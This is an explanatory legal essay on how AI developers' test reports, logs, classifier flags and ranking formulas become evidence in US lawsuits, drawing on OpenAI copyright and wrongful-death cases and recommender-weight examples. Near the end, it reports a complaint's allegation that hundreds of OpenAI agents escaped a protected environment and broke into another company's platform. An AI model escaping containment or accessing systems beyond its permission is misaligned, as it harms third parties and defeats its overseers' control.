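# When Inspectable AI Becomes Evidence Against Its Developer

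## What records an AI developer holds and how a lawsuit reaches them

Companies that build AI systems test them, keep logs of how people use them and, increasingly, study their internal workings. The resulting records help engineers find faults, but in the United States they can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Anyone who sues a company can make it hand over relevant documents and data during a stage of the case called discovery. A document that describes a fault and was written before anyone was harmed can help prove that the company knew of the danger. Companies may therefore have a reason to test less, write less down, or prefer systems that nobody can inspect.

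Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines. A tester runs 200 long conversations in which the user keeps pressing for a higher dose, and in six of them the assistant drops its warning and gives a dose that could kill. If the tester writes a report with the prompts, the six transcripts, the failure rate and a guess at the cause, other engineers can reproduce the fault and check whether a fix works. But if the fix fails, or management releases the assistant without it, and a user dies, the family's lawyers will ask for that report and will want to read the transcripts to a jury. If the tester instead just mentions the problem over lunch, the lawyers will have less evidence, though they can still question the tester under oath, and the fault is less likely to be fixed.

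### What is in the files

Here, an internal record means any document, test result, log or reading of a model that a developer holds about its own system. The main kinds differ a good deal in what a plaintiff could do with them.

| Internal record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test reports | How often a fault appeared under stated conditions, and when the developer had the result | How often the fault appears among real users |
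| Red-team findings, from deliberate attempts to make the system fail or do harm | That a person could produce the harm, and by what steps | Whether an ordinary user would ever take those steps |
| Staff messages | Who had heard of a problem, when, and what they thought of it | Whether the writer was right, or serious |
| User logs | What the system told a particular person | Why it gave that answer |
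| Safety-classifier scores, from a second model that screens conversations for signs of danger | That an automatic alarm went off, and at what point | Whether any employee saw it, and whether it was a false alarm |
| Written reasoning, the working that many models put into words before they answer | Which considerations appeared in the text | Whether that text matches the computation behind the answer |
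| Reward functions, the formulas that score a model's behaviour in training | What the developer chose to reward | What goal the model picked up as a result |
| Weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's responses | How the system behaves on a new prompt, if an expert can run it | What the developer knew; nor can anyone simply read a fault off the numbers |
| Readings of internal activity, which try to tell what a model is representing as it runs | That a pattern researchers associate with, say, deception occurred | Whether the pattern means what the researchers think |

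Someone has to decide to produce a test report or a red-team finding, but a running service generates logs and classifier scores automatically. A developer that wants fewer of these automatic records has to turn something off, usually something it needs for debugging or catching abuse.

Model weights are unusual because they let the other side do its own testing. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the publishers' experts sent the company's models more than 250 million prompts, including some to models that OpenAI had never released. The figure comes from OpenAI's brief, as reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A developer that skips a test therefore cannot count on the result staying unknown, though an opponent's later test cannot prove that the developer had the result at the time of release.

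### What the family would have to prove

The legal claim determines which of these records matter. A firm is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable firm would have taken in the circumstances. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. If a $100,000 delay would have removed a one-in-fifty chance of a $10 million loss, then P × L is $200,000 and the developer should have waited. Juries rarely do this calculation, but the obvious places to look are the tester's report for P and an engineer's estimate of the repair time for B.

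Under strict liability, a seller is liable if a defective product causes injury, no matter how careful the seller was. This rule applies to products, and US courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product.

A design defect is a fault in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable danger. Courts in some states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Records of options that engineers considered and rejected are directly relevant to the alternative-design test but barely relevant to the consumer-expectations test.

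Failure to warn is a separate ground for liability. Even a product made as safe as possible may need a warning, and in most states the maker has a duty to warn of dangers it knew or should have known about.

Punitive damages are money that a court awards to punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the loss. The plaintiff must prove more than carelessness, typically malice or a conscious disregard for other people's safety, and many states require clear and convincing evidence of it. Proof of what the developer knew matters most in claims for these damages.

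### One request, from service to judgment

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI models. The case involves no claim of physical injury, but the federal rules of discovery are the same for copyright and wrongful death claims, so the litigation is a detailed example of how those rules apply to an AI developer.

On February 23, 2024, the Times served its first requests. One sought documents about the use of Times content in training, and another sought a list of every data sample in the training sets, according to a motion that the Times and four other groups of publishers filed in July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the data instead of giving them copies. In September 2024 it proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on laptops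 under tight controls, and the court ordered one.

A party may request anything that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless a privilege protects it, such as the one for confidential legal advice. Training data was clearly relevant to a claim about training. The relevance of users' conversation logs was harder to establish, since hardly any of them involve a newspaper. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations in dispute had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs copied the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in the case, did not find this objection decisive. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that logs without the plaintiffs' content could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the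 doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. If a defendant argues that something rarely happens, the conversations in which it didn't happen become relevant too. The maker of the medicines assistant would face the same problem if it told a jury that the dangerous answer was a rare event.

Proportionality limits how much material a party must hand over. A judge weighs the burden of a request against the stakes, the parties' resources, their access to the information and the likely use of the material. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million.

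The size of a sample can decide what anyone finds in it. OpenAI had earlier relied on Cochran's formula, a standard rule for choosing sample sizes:

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share to be estimated, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is a constant set by the level of confidence (1.96 for 95%). If p is one half, which requires the largest sample, and the margin is one percentage point, n is 9,604, even if the full set runs to billions. A sample of that size is ample for measuring something common, but a fault that occurs about once in a million conversations has only roughly a 1% chance of appearing in it at all.

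On November 7, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs by November 14 or within seven days after it finished removing identifying details. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing those details would fail to protect its users when combined with the existing protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. She also pointed to a California case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of 5 million records from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

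OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It wanted to run a search itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI says it complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case.

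On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets of 78 million and 10 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that tracks AI copyright suits, which quotes the order. These 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they were the most likely to contain copied text. The order also required OpenAI to produce portions of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. Five months earlier, Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce most of a batch of staff emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. She rejected the company's claims of confidentiality because the messages did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's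 *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

The publishers say they still did not get everything. In their July 2026 motion, they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that it kept deleting conversations after a court order to preserve them. Wang (2025), in an earlier order in the same litigation, traced the issue to January 2025. The publishers also allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its data efficiently, although it could. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to instruct the jury that the full logs would have revealed substantial copying. OpenAI's spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal answer in August, the company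 accused the publishers of looking for an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The motion was still pending in September.

No jury has seen any of this yet. If one does, the rule against hearsay will be little help to OpenAI. That rule generally keeps out statements made outside court, but a company's opponent may use what its employees wrote about their own work while they worked there. A judge can still exclude a document if the risk that it will unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports an internal message that could be read to a jury, in which Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, described AI products as "largely substitutive" and as an "existential threat" to publishers. Whether a product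 substitutes for the original is one of the main questions in a fair use dispute.

OpenAI now uses the logs it fought to withhold as evidence in its own defense. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI's main exhibit on copying is the 20 million conversations. According to PPC Land's account of the brief, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in them, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts reported rates no higher. Across all 108 million conversations, the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged cases. OpenAI repeated the count of 24 in an October 23 brief, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). As of November 11, 2026, Stein had not ruled. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports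 that he had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

### Where discovery stops

A request for documents reaches only documents that already exist, so it cannot require a developer to run a new test or write a new memo. This is much of why avoiding tests and written records can look attractive before a lawsuit.

Judges also refuse some requests for evidence. In the OpenAI litigation, the publishers asked for evaluations the company had carried out after the suit began, or at least a list of those it was withholding as privileged. The court denied the request but left them free to ask again. Companies that are not parties to a case have more protection. In September 2026, a magistrate judge refused to let authors and publishers suing Meta obtain evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about downloading, licensing and the market, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors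 and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

Getting records on this scale is also expensive. The publishers say their demand for sanctions followed at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings, and the order for the 20 million logs came more than twenty months after the Times's first requests. A bereaved family could not pay for that, but it would not need to if it wanted only one test report and the related messages. A developer can find those at little expense, so it would have a weak argument that producing them is a burden.

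In most of continental Europe the family would start from a worse position, because each side proves its case largely with evidence it already has. A German court may order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but the plaintiff has to know roughly what to ask for. Lawyers also do not question the other side's employees under oath before trial, so a test report that no outsider has heard of will probably stay undisclosed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive reduces this disadvantage for products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.

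Even before that change, a European claimant could seek a developer's documents through the US courts. A US federal statute lets a district court order a person or company in its district to produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding. The judge has discretion to refuse, but a claimant suing in Munich may be able to obtain a report that a developer keeps at its San Francisco headquarters.

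## How an internal record raises what a developer may have to pay

For some claims, the tester's report on the medicines assistant saves the family's lawyers the cost of hiring an expert, but without the report they may have no case for punitive damages.

### One report under four rules

To prove negligence, the family must show that a reasonable firm would have foreseen the danger. The most direct way is to prove notice, which means that the developer knew of the danger, or had been told of it, before the harm. Published research and other customers' complaints may show that chat assistants in general drop their warnings under pressure, and a court can judge a firm by what it should have known. But neither this outside evidence nor an expert's test after the death can establish what this developer knew about this model three weeks before release. The developer would also argue that a fault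 is easy to find once somebody has died from it. It could hardly argue this if its own tester had already recorded the fault in a dated report.

Internal records expose AI developers more than they expose many manufacturers. Plaintiffs in asbestos cases could use medical journals to prove what the manufacturers should have known. But before a developer releases a model, only its staff and the testers it invites can examine the model, so nearly all the evidence of that model's particular faults is in the company's files.

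The developer can also use the report in its defense. The tester pushed hard, and 194 of the 200 conversations still went as they should. If engineers then fixed the fault, the report is evidence of care. The report hurts the developer most if nobody acted on it.

In a claim for failure to warn, a record can help show that the developer's warning was inadequate. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes may be enough for a danger that nobody has identified. It is much harder to defend if the developer had a document describing how the assistant stated a lethal dose to a persistent user, because the family can ask why the notice left that out. In California, even the strict-liability version of this claim covers only dangers that were known or knowable from the science of the time, so the developer's knowledge matters even though strict liability is supposed to ignore it. Many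 states also require a seller to warn after the sale if it learns of a serious danger and can reach the people at risk. Unlike a toaster maker, which often doesn't know who its customers are, a chat service can show a message to every user within the hour, so a report written after release may create this duty almost at once. The family must still prove that a warning would have changed what happened, which the report does little to show.

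In states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design, the family would normally pay an expert to propose one. The developer's expert would then testify that the change was too expensive or would have spoiled the product. That argument is much weaker if the developer's engineers had already tried the change on the same model and estimated that it would take two weeks. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. The rule does not cover a fix that engineers designed before the injury and management postponed. In strict-liability cases, California courts admit even repairs made after the injury.

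All three of these routes lead to compensation for the family's loss, which is the same size whatever the developer knew. The report makes the developer more likely to pay that compensation but does not increase the amount. Punitive damages add to what the developer must pay. In 1981, a California appeals court applied the test of conscious disregard to a carmaker in Grimshaw v. Ford, the Pinto fire case, which Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages* reprints. Florida jurors must find something like reckless disregard of human life before awarding punitive damages, according to the jury researcher Vidmar (2004) in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*.

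Evidence from outside a company almost never proves a state of mind. California law makes the family's task harder. A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" (someone with real power over company policy) took part in the wrong, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. The tester's knowledge is therefore not enough, and the family needs the email that forwarded the report to a vice-president, preferably with the reply.

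California also forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, so the company must pay them itself. The US Supreme Court set a rough ceiling in State Farm v. Campbell (2003), saying that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the family's loss came to $10 million, the company could still owe about $90 million more in punitive damages.

Punitive awards are uncommon. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted an average of about 23 a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998. Slightly over 7% were in product-liability cases, or roughly 16 in ten years. But most lawsuits settle, and a developer with a damaging document in its files will usually pay more to settle so that a jury doesn't read it.

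### Does writing down the trade-off make it worse?

Lawyers sometimes ask a jury to punish a company for weighing safety against cost at all. The economist Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how people respond to this, shortly after a Los Angeles jury's $4.8 billion punitive award against General Motors. One example was the death of Sergio Jimenez, aged six, who fell from his mother's Chrysler minivan when the rear door opened in a crash. According to Viscusi, Chrysler had estimated that a better latch would cost $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents a vehicle, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. A federal appeals court threw out that award in 2001.

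*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) describes a study in which Viscusi gave a car-accident scenario to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. In every version, the carmaker knew that a defective electrical system had led to ten burn deaths a year and decided not to change the design. In some versions, it decided without comparing costs and benefits. In others, it first compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives the change would save, valuing each life at either $800,000, based on average compensation awards, or $4 million, a federal road-safety agency's figure (a note in Feigenson's review puts the agency's figure at $3 million). In one version, the company also overestimated the cost of the change.

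By Learned Hand's formula, a sound analysis showing that a precaution costs more than it saves should clear the company of negligence. But the participants' median punitive award was ten times as high when the company had done an analysis as when it had not, and the geometric mean was one and a half times as high. A geometric mean multiplies n awards together and takes the nth root, so a few very large awards affect it less than they affect an ordinary average.

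The two ratios differ enough that it matters which one a developer's lawyer quotes. The increase of a half is probably the safer guide, because people asked for a sum of money tend to write round numbers, and a median can jump from $1 million to $10 million when a few of them change their answers. Even that increase is not firmly established, since Feigenson points out that the difference in awards missed the usual test of statistical significance. If the analysis had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large between five and ten times in a hundred.

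The evidence on how many participants awarded punitive damages at all is less clear. Viscusi wrote in the published abstract only that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, but wrote in the working paper's abstract that such analyses made them more frequent. The share of participants awarding them may have had little room to rise. In another experiment that Feigenson describes, 84% voted for punitive damages over an aircraft defect even though repairing it would have cost more than the expected accident losses.

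Awards were larger against a company that valued a life at $4 million than against one that used $800,000, even though the higher figure leads a company to fix more faults. The geometric mean was 20% higher and the median nearly three times as high. If a repair costs $30 million and would save ten lives, a company using the lower figure counts the benefit as $8 million and refuses the repair, while a company using the higher figure counts it as $40 million and goes ahead. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to anchoring, the tendency to settle near whatever number one has just seen. Jurors have no legal formula for turning outrage into dollars, but they had seen a dollar figure for a death in the company's analysis.

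Participants also did not punish the company more for a worse decision, such as when the repair would have cost $1 million per life saved instead of $4 million, or when the company had miscalculated. In a later experiment, Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost. The size of the awards varied with how the lawyers presented the analysis, so a defendant may have some control over how much it has to pay.

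Viscusi attributed the results partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was beforehand. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted the figures for the sake of argument but disputed this explanation. All the participants, including those who had not read about an analysis, knew that people had died, so knowledge of the outcome cannot by itself explain why the groups differed. Viscusi also had no evidence that people who read about the analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun thought a clash of values could explain at least some of the result, because many people consider it wrong to trade deaths against costs, even when the arithmetic is right. If so, explaining the arithmetic more clearly to a jury will not help the company much.

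Feigenson suggests the more ordinary explanation that participants who read about a car company, burn deaths and a cost analysis may have thought of the Ford Pinto and assumed that this company was just as bad. A case against an AI developer would not remind jurors of the Pinto, though by now it may remind them of other technology companies.

Vidmar objects to the method. He was reviewing a 2002 book that reprinted the car study with other experiments on punitive damages. Exxon, which was appealing a $5.3 billion verdict over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for much of the research. One experiment described the whole trial in thirteen sentences, two of which gave the defendant's side. Vidmar's detailed criticisms concern these other experiments (he mistakes one of them for the car study), but the car study has a similar weakness. Its participants answered a survey individually, whereas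 a real jury would hear the engineers explain their analysis and would have to argue about it. It is hard to say how that would change the result. In an experiment with more than 500 six-person mock juries, 27% of the dollar awards equalled or exceeded the highest sum that any member had wanted beforehand. Vidmar replies that jurors who hear almost nothing from the defence will naturally persuade each other to award more.

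MacCoun seems right to caution that such simulations can show that a bias exists but cannot measure its size in real trials. Viscusi's car study is also limited as a guide to AI testing, because the carmaker knew about the deaths in every version and only the effect of a written trade-off was measured. An AI developer deciding whether to run a test is deciding whether to learn of a danger, and the study did not measure the effect of that choice.

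In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi blamed the courts' hostility to risk analyses for one company's failure to think systematically about safety. He urged companies to value lives more highly, citing a government figure of $9.1 million. On his own evidence, doing so would increase the awards against them, and he also proposed legal protection for risk analyses.

### Automated flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

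Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence in California state court in San Francisco.

Much of the parents' case on notice rests on OpenAI's own monitoring software. They allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. If they prove this, they will have evidence that OpenAI's systems could recognise the danger during the conversations. They will also have to establish what, if anything, a high score triggered.

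The flags support the design claim too. The parents say that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already blocks users who ask for copyrighted material. Any user can discover that block, so this part of the argument hardly depends on internal records. But only OpenAI could have known about the scores at the time. Bloomberg Law reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Because the parents are suing in California and pleading strict liability, they may be able to show a jury any improvements that followed.

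The scores are much weaker evidence for punitive damages, because software can flag a message without any officer or managing agent hearing of it. In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. TIME (2025) reported that this could increase the damages, and that the parents' lawyers would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

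The new allegations in the parents' *First Amended Complaint* are therefore about decisions that people made. Until May 2024, the parents say, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. Five days before launching a new model, GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to keep the user talking. In February 2025 it allegedly took self-harm off its list of forbidden content, and Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The parents also allege that Altman bypassed safety procedures to speed up the launch and that staff overrode recommendations to delay it. They sued ten employees and ten investors as "John Does" and say they will add the names when they learn them, and OpenAI's internal messages are an obvious place to look for those names.

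OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That count comes from the same conversations the parents rely on.

### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June but did not refer her to the police. Systems that scan for misuse had detected the account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has said it considered a referral, The Associated Press (2026) reported. Some members of its safety team had urged the company to make one, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible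 for Mass Shooting* (2026). Altman later wrote in a letter quoted by Newsday that he was "deeply sorry" for not alerting law enforcement.

Plaintiffs usually need discovery to learn facts like these, but OpenAI has admitted the main ones, so the argument is mostly about their legal effect. Ordinarily, a person has no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim. It is unsettled whether a company that reads a user's violent conversations is in a similar position. The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. For that claim, they must prove that the company actually knew of the wrong, not just that it should have known. It is unclear whether a ban eight months earlier for discussing gun violence is enough to show that.

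A wounded girl's parents sued in March 2026, and in April seven families filed suits in the federal court for Northern California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that another 30 plaintiffs, including teachers and students, filed there in September. The later suits allege that officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No court has found that this happened, but the allegation could matter a great deal for punitive damages, because under California's rule for companies a refusal by a senior executive counts for much more than the same refusal by a moderator.

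British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation, and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

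Whatever OpenAI's reasons, moving the litigation to Canada would probably reduce what the same records could cost it. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and they rarely award punitive damages, and in far smaller amounts than U.S. courts do. A British Columbia statute also keeps apologies out of evidence in civil cases and might cover Altman's letter. However, OpenAI lost a bid to keep Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

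### Public warnings as evidence

A plaintiff does not always need discovery. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court in San Francisco. They want a freeze on development of the most advanced models (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice but cannot award damages. If the nonprofits won, the companies would have to stop part of their business.

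The opening pages of the nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* consist largely of the defendants' own statements and reports of incidents. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They cite a securities filing, amended two days before the suit, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also say that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. They argue from this that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

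A report that a company's agents broke into a named system is more useful evidence than an executive's forecast about future AI. The forecast is some evidence that the executive considers the technology dangerous, but it doesn't identify a fault in any model now on sale. The report is much closer to the notice that an injured person would have to prove. The companies could not have chosen to withhold all of these statements, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and securities law requires a company in that position to disclose its material risks. A developer defending a failure-to-warn claim would itself want to show the jury some of the same public warnings.

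The nonprofits also call the most advanced systems "black boxes" and argue that the companies cannot protect the public because they do not sufficiently understand how their models work internally. If a developer chose to build systems nobody can read so that it would have fewer damaging records, that argument would be easier to make against it.

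## Written objectives and learned objectives as evidence

A developer can give a system an inspectable objective, which is a written rule or scoring formula that people can read and edit. Or it can train the system on examples and feedback, and the system may then pick up a learned objective, a goal that nobody wrote down. The two kinds of system can make the same choices and injure the same people, but lawyers for those people will find very different evidence in the developers' files.

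### A recommender that puts a price on distress

Imagine a video app that ranks clips by this formula:

score = m − 20p

Here m is the predicted number of minutes a user will watch, and p is the probability that the user will file a distress report, a complaint that the clip was harmful or upsetting. In effect, one distress report cancels out 20 minutes of viewing. For a clip with a 1% risk, 20p is 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, so the clip ranks above a harmless one if its predicted viewing time is more than 12 seconds longer.

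Suppose the app is choosing between two clips for a 14-year-old girl. One is about extreme dieting, with five minutes of expected viewing and a 1% risk, so it scores 4.8. The other is about cooking, with 4.7 minutes and no risk, so it scores 4.7. The app plays the dieting clip and hundreds like it over the following months, and the girl ends up in hospital. Her parents sue and ask for the formula and its change history. The history shows that the weight on risk was 50 until March, when a vice-president approved a cut to 20 because viewing time was down.

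At 50, the dieting clip would have scored 4.5 and lost. In fact, any number above 30 would have put the cooking clip first. The parents therefore have an alternative design that the company was actually using until March, and they know who approved the change. If the vice-president had real power over company policy, the approval may also meet California's test for punitive damages. Their lawyer will probably convert the minutes into money too, and compare the result with Ford's Pinto memo. If the app earns a cent a minute from advertising, the jury will hear that the company priced a child's distress at 20 cents. (If Viscusi is right about anchoring, such a small figure might even hold the award down, but few defence lawyers would want to rely on that.)

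The company can reasonably answer that most distress reports may be about nothing worse than a jump scare, and that subtracting something for distress is more careful than counting only minutes.

A rival app ranks the same two clips in the same order, but it uses a single network trained on viewing histories and users' ratings, and the number 20 isn't written anywhere in it. Parents suing the rival get the weights and the training data. Their expert could run thousands of pairs of clips through the network to measure how much extra viewing makes up for a given risk. Suppose the answer is about 20 minutes per report. If the rival's expert tests other clips, gets anything from 5 to 60 minutes, and testifies that the network has no fixed rate, both experts could be right.

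If the jury believes the parents' expert, that number can support a claim for compensation, because it describes how the product behaves. It does little for punitive damages, because nobody at the company had seen it before the lawsuit. The parents might do better to ask who chose the training data. If the rival trained its network only on minutes watched, they can argue that the rival itself gave distress no weight.

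### Weights in real feeds

Facebook used a points system of this kind. From 2017, its ranking formula counted each of five new emoji reactions, including "angry", as worth five likes, according to Merrill and Oremus's 2021 Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook did not publish these weights. They became public because Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator, as The Hill reported in *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

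The five points Facebook gave each angry click are easy to misread. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger although all five reactions had the same weight. Users also clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, according to Reason (2021), so love added roughly 26 times as many points across the feed. The objection is fair for the feed as a whole, but it would help Facebook less against a plaintiff who complained about posts that mostly made people angry, because the angry clicks still pushed those posts up.

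Facebook's weights also have a change history. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in steps, reaching zero in September 2020, after which its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and were no less active. That finding would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff who has to prove a reasonable alternative design. But if the injury came before the change, the rule against using later repairs as evidence could keep the change itself out of a negligence case in federal court.

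The company also cut scores by 50 to 90% for posts that its software judged likely to be harmful, according to the newsletter article *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. A harmful post would still outrank a harmless one if its original score was more than twice as high, with a 50% cut, or more than ten times as high, with a 90% cut. A lawyer could present either multiple as how much more engagement a post needed for Facebook to accept its harm.

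Twitter published its formula voluntarily in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, called it the first such release by a major social media platform. The formula closely resembled the invented recommender's. Trained models predicted how likely a user was to like, answer or report a tweet, and the formula multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. The weight was −369 for a report and −74 for milder negative feedback, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A 1% chance of a report therefore took 3.69 points off a tweet's score.

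Narayanan pointed out that the formula was not in the code, because Twitter changed the weights often and stored them separately. A plaintiff who asked only for source code would miss the most useful number. He also warned against reading a score as a measure of reach. Doubling a tweet's score might more than double its audience or increase it by much less, because users react to what they see and the system then responds to their reactions. The plaintiff would still have to show what a different weight would have changed, and the best evidence of that is usually the platform's own experiments.

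Twitter, now called X, has since moved much more of the work into a trained network. In a description of its ranking code, X (2026) states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. The network uses a user's past behaviour to predict the probability of each of 15 actions. But X still combines these probabilities with a written formula, which is what a plaintiff would most want. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. The description omits the values of the weights, which a court could order X to produce.

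### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's driver-assistance software had a written rule that allowed cars to break traffic law. In January 2022 the company filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Carmakers must file this form when they recall vehicles in the US over a safety defect. The report describes a function called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without fully stopping. The car did this only if seven conditions held, including that the driver had switched the function on, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

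Tesla had introduced the function on October 20, 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided on a recall the day after the second meeting and switched the function off with a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

If someone had been injured, the victim's lawyer would have had a speed and a release date from the form, and would probably have obtained the names of the people who approved the function through discovery. The list of conditions would also have narrowed the dispute. If the car had rolled through the stop and hit a cyclist, the software had either failed to detect the cyclist or failed to follow its own rule, and the car's logs might show which. Tesla could have used the same list to show the jury that it had considered cyclists.

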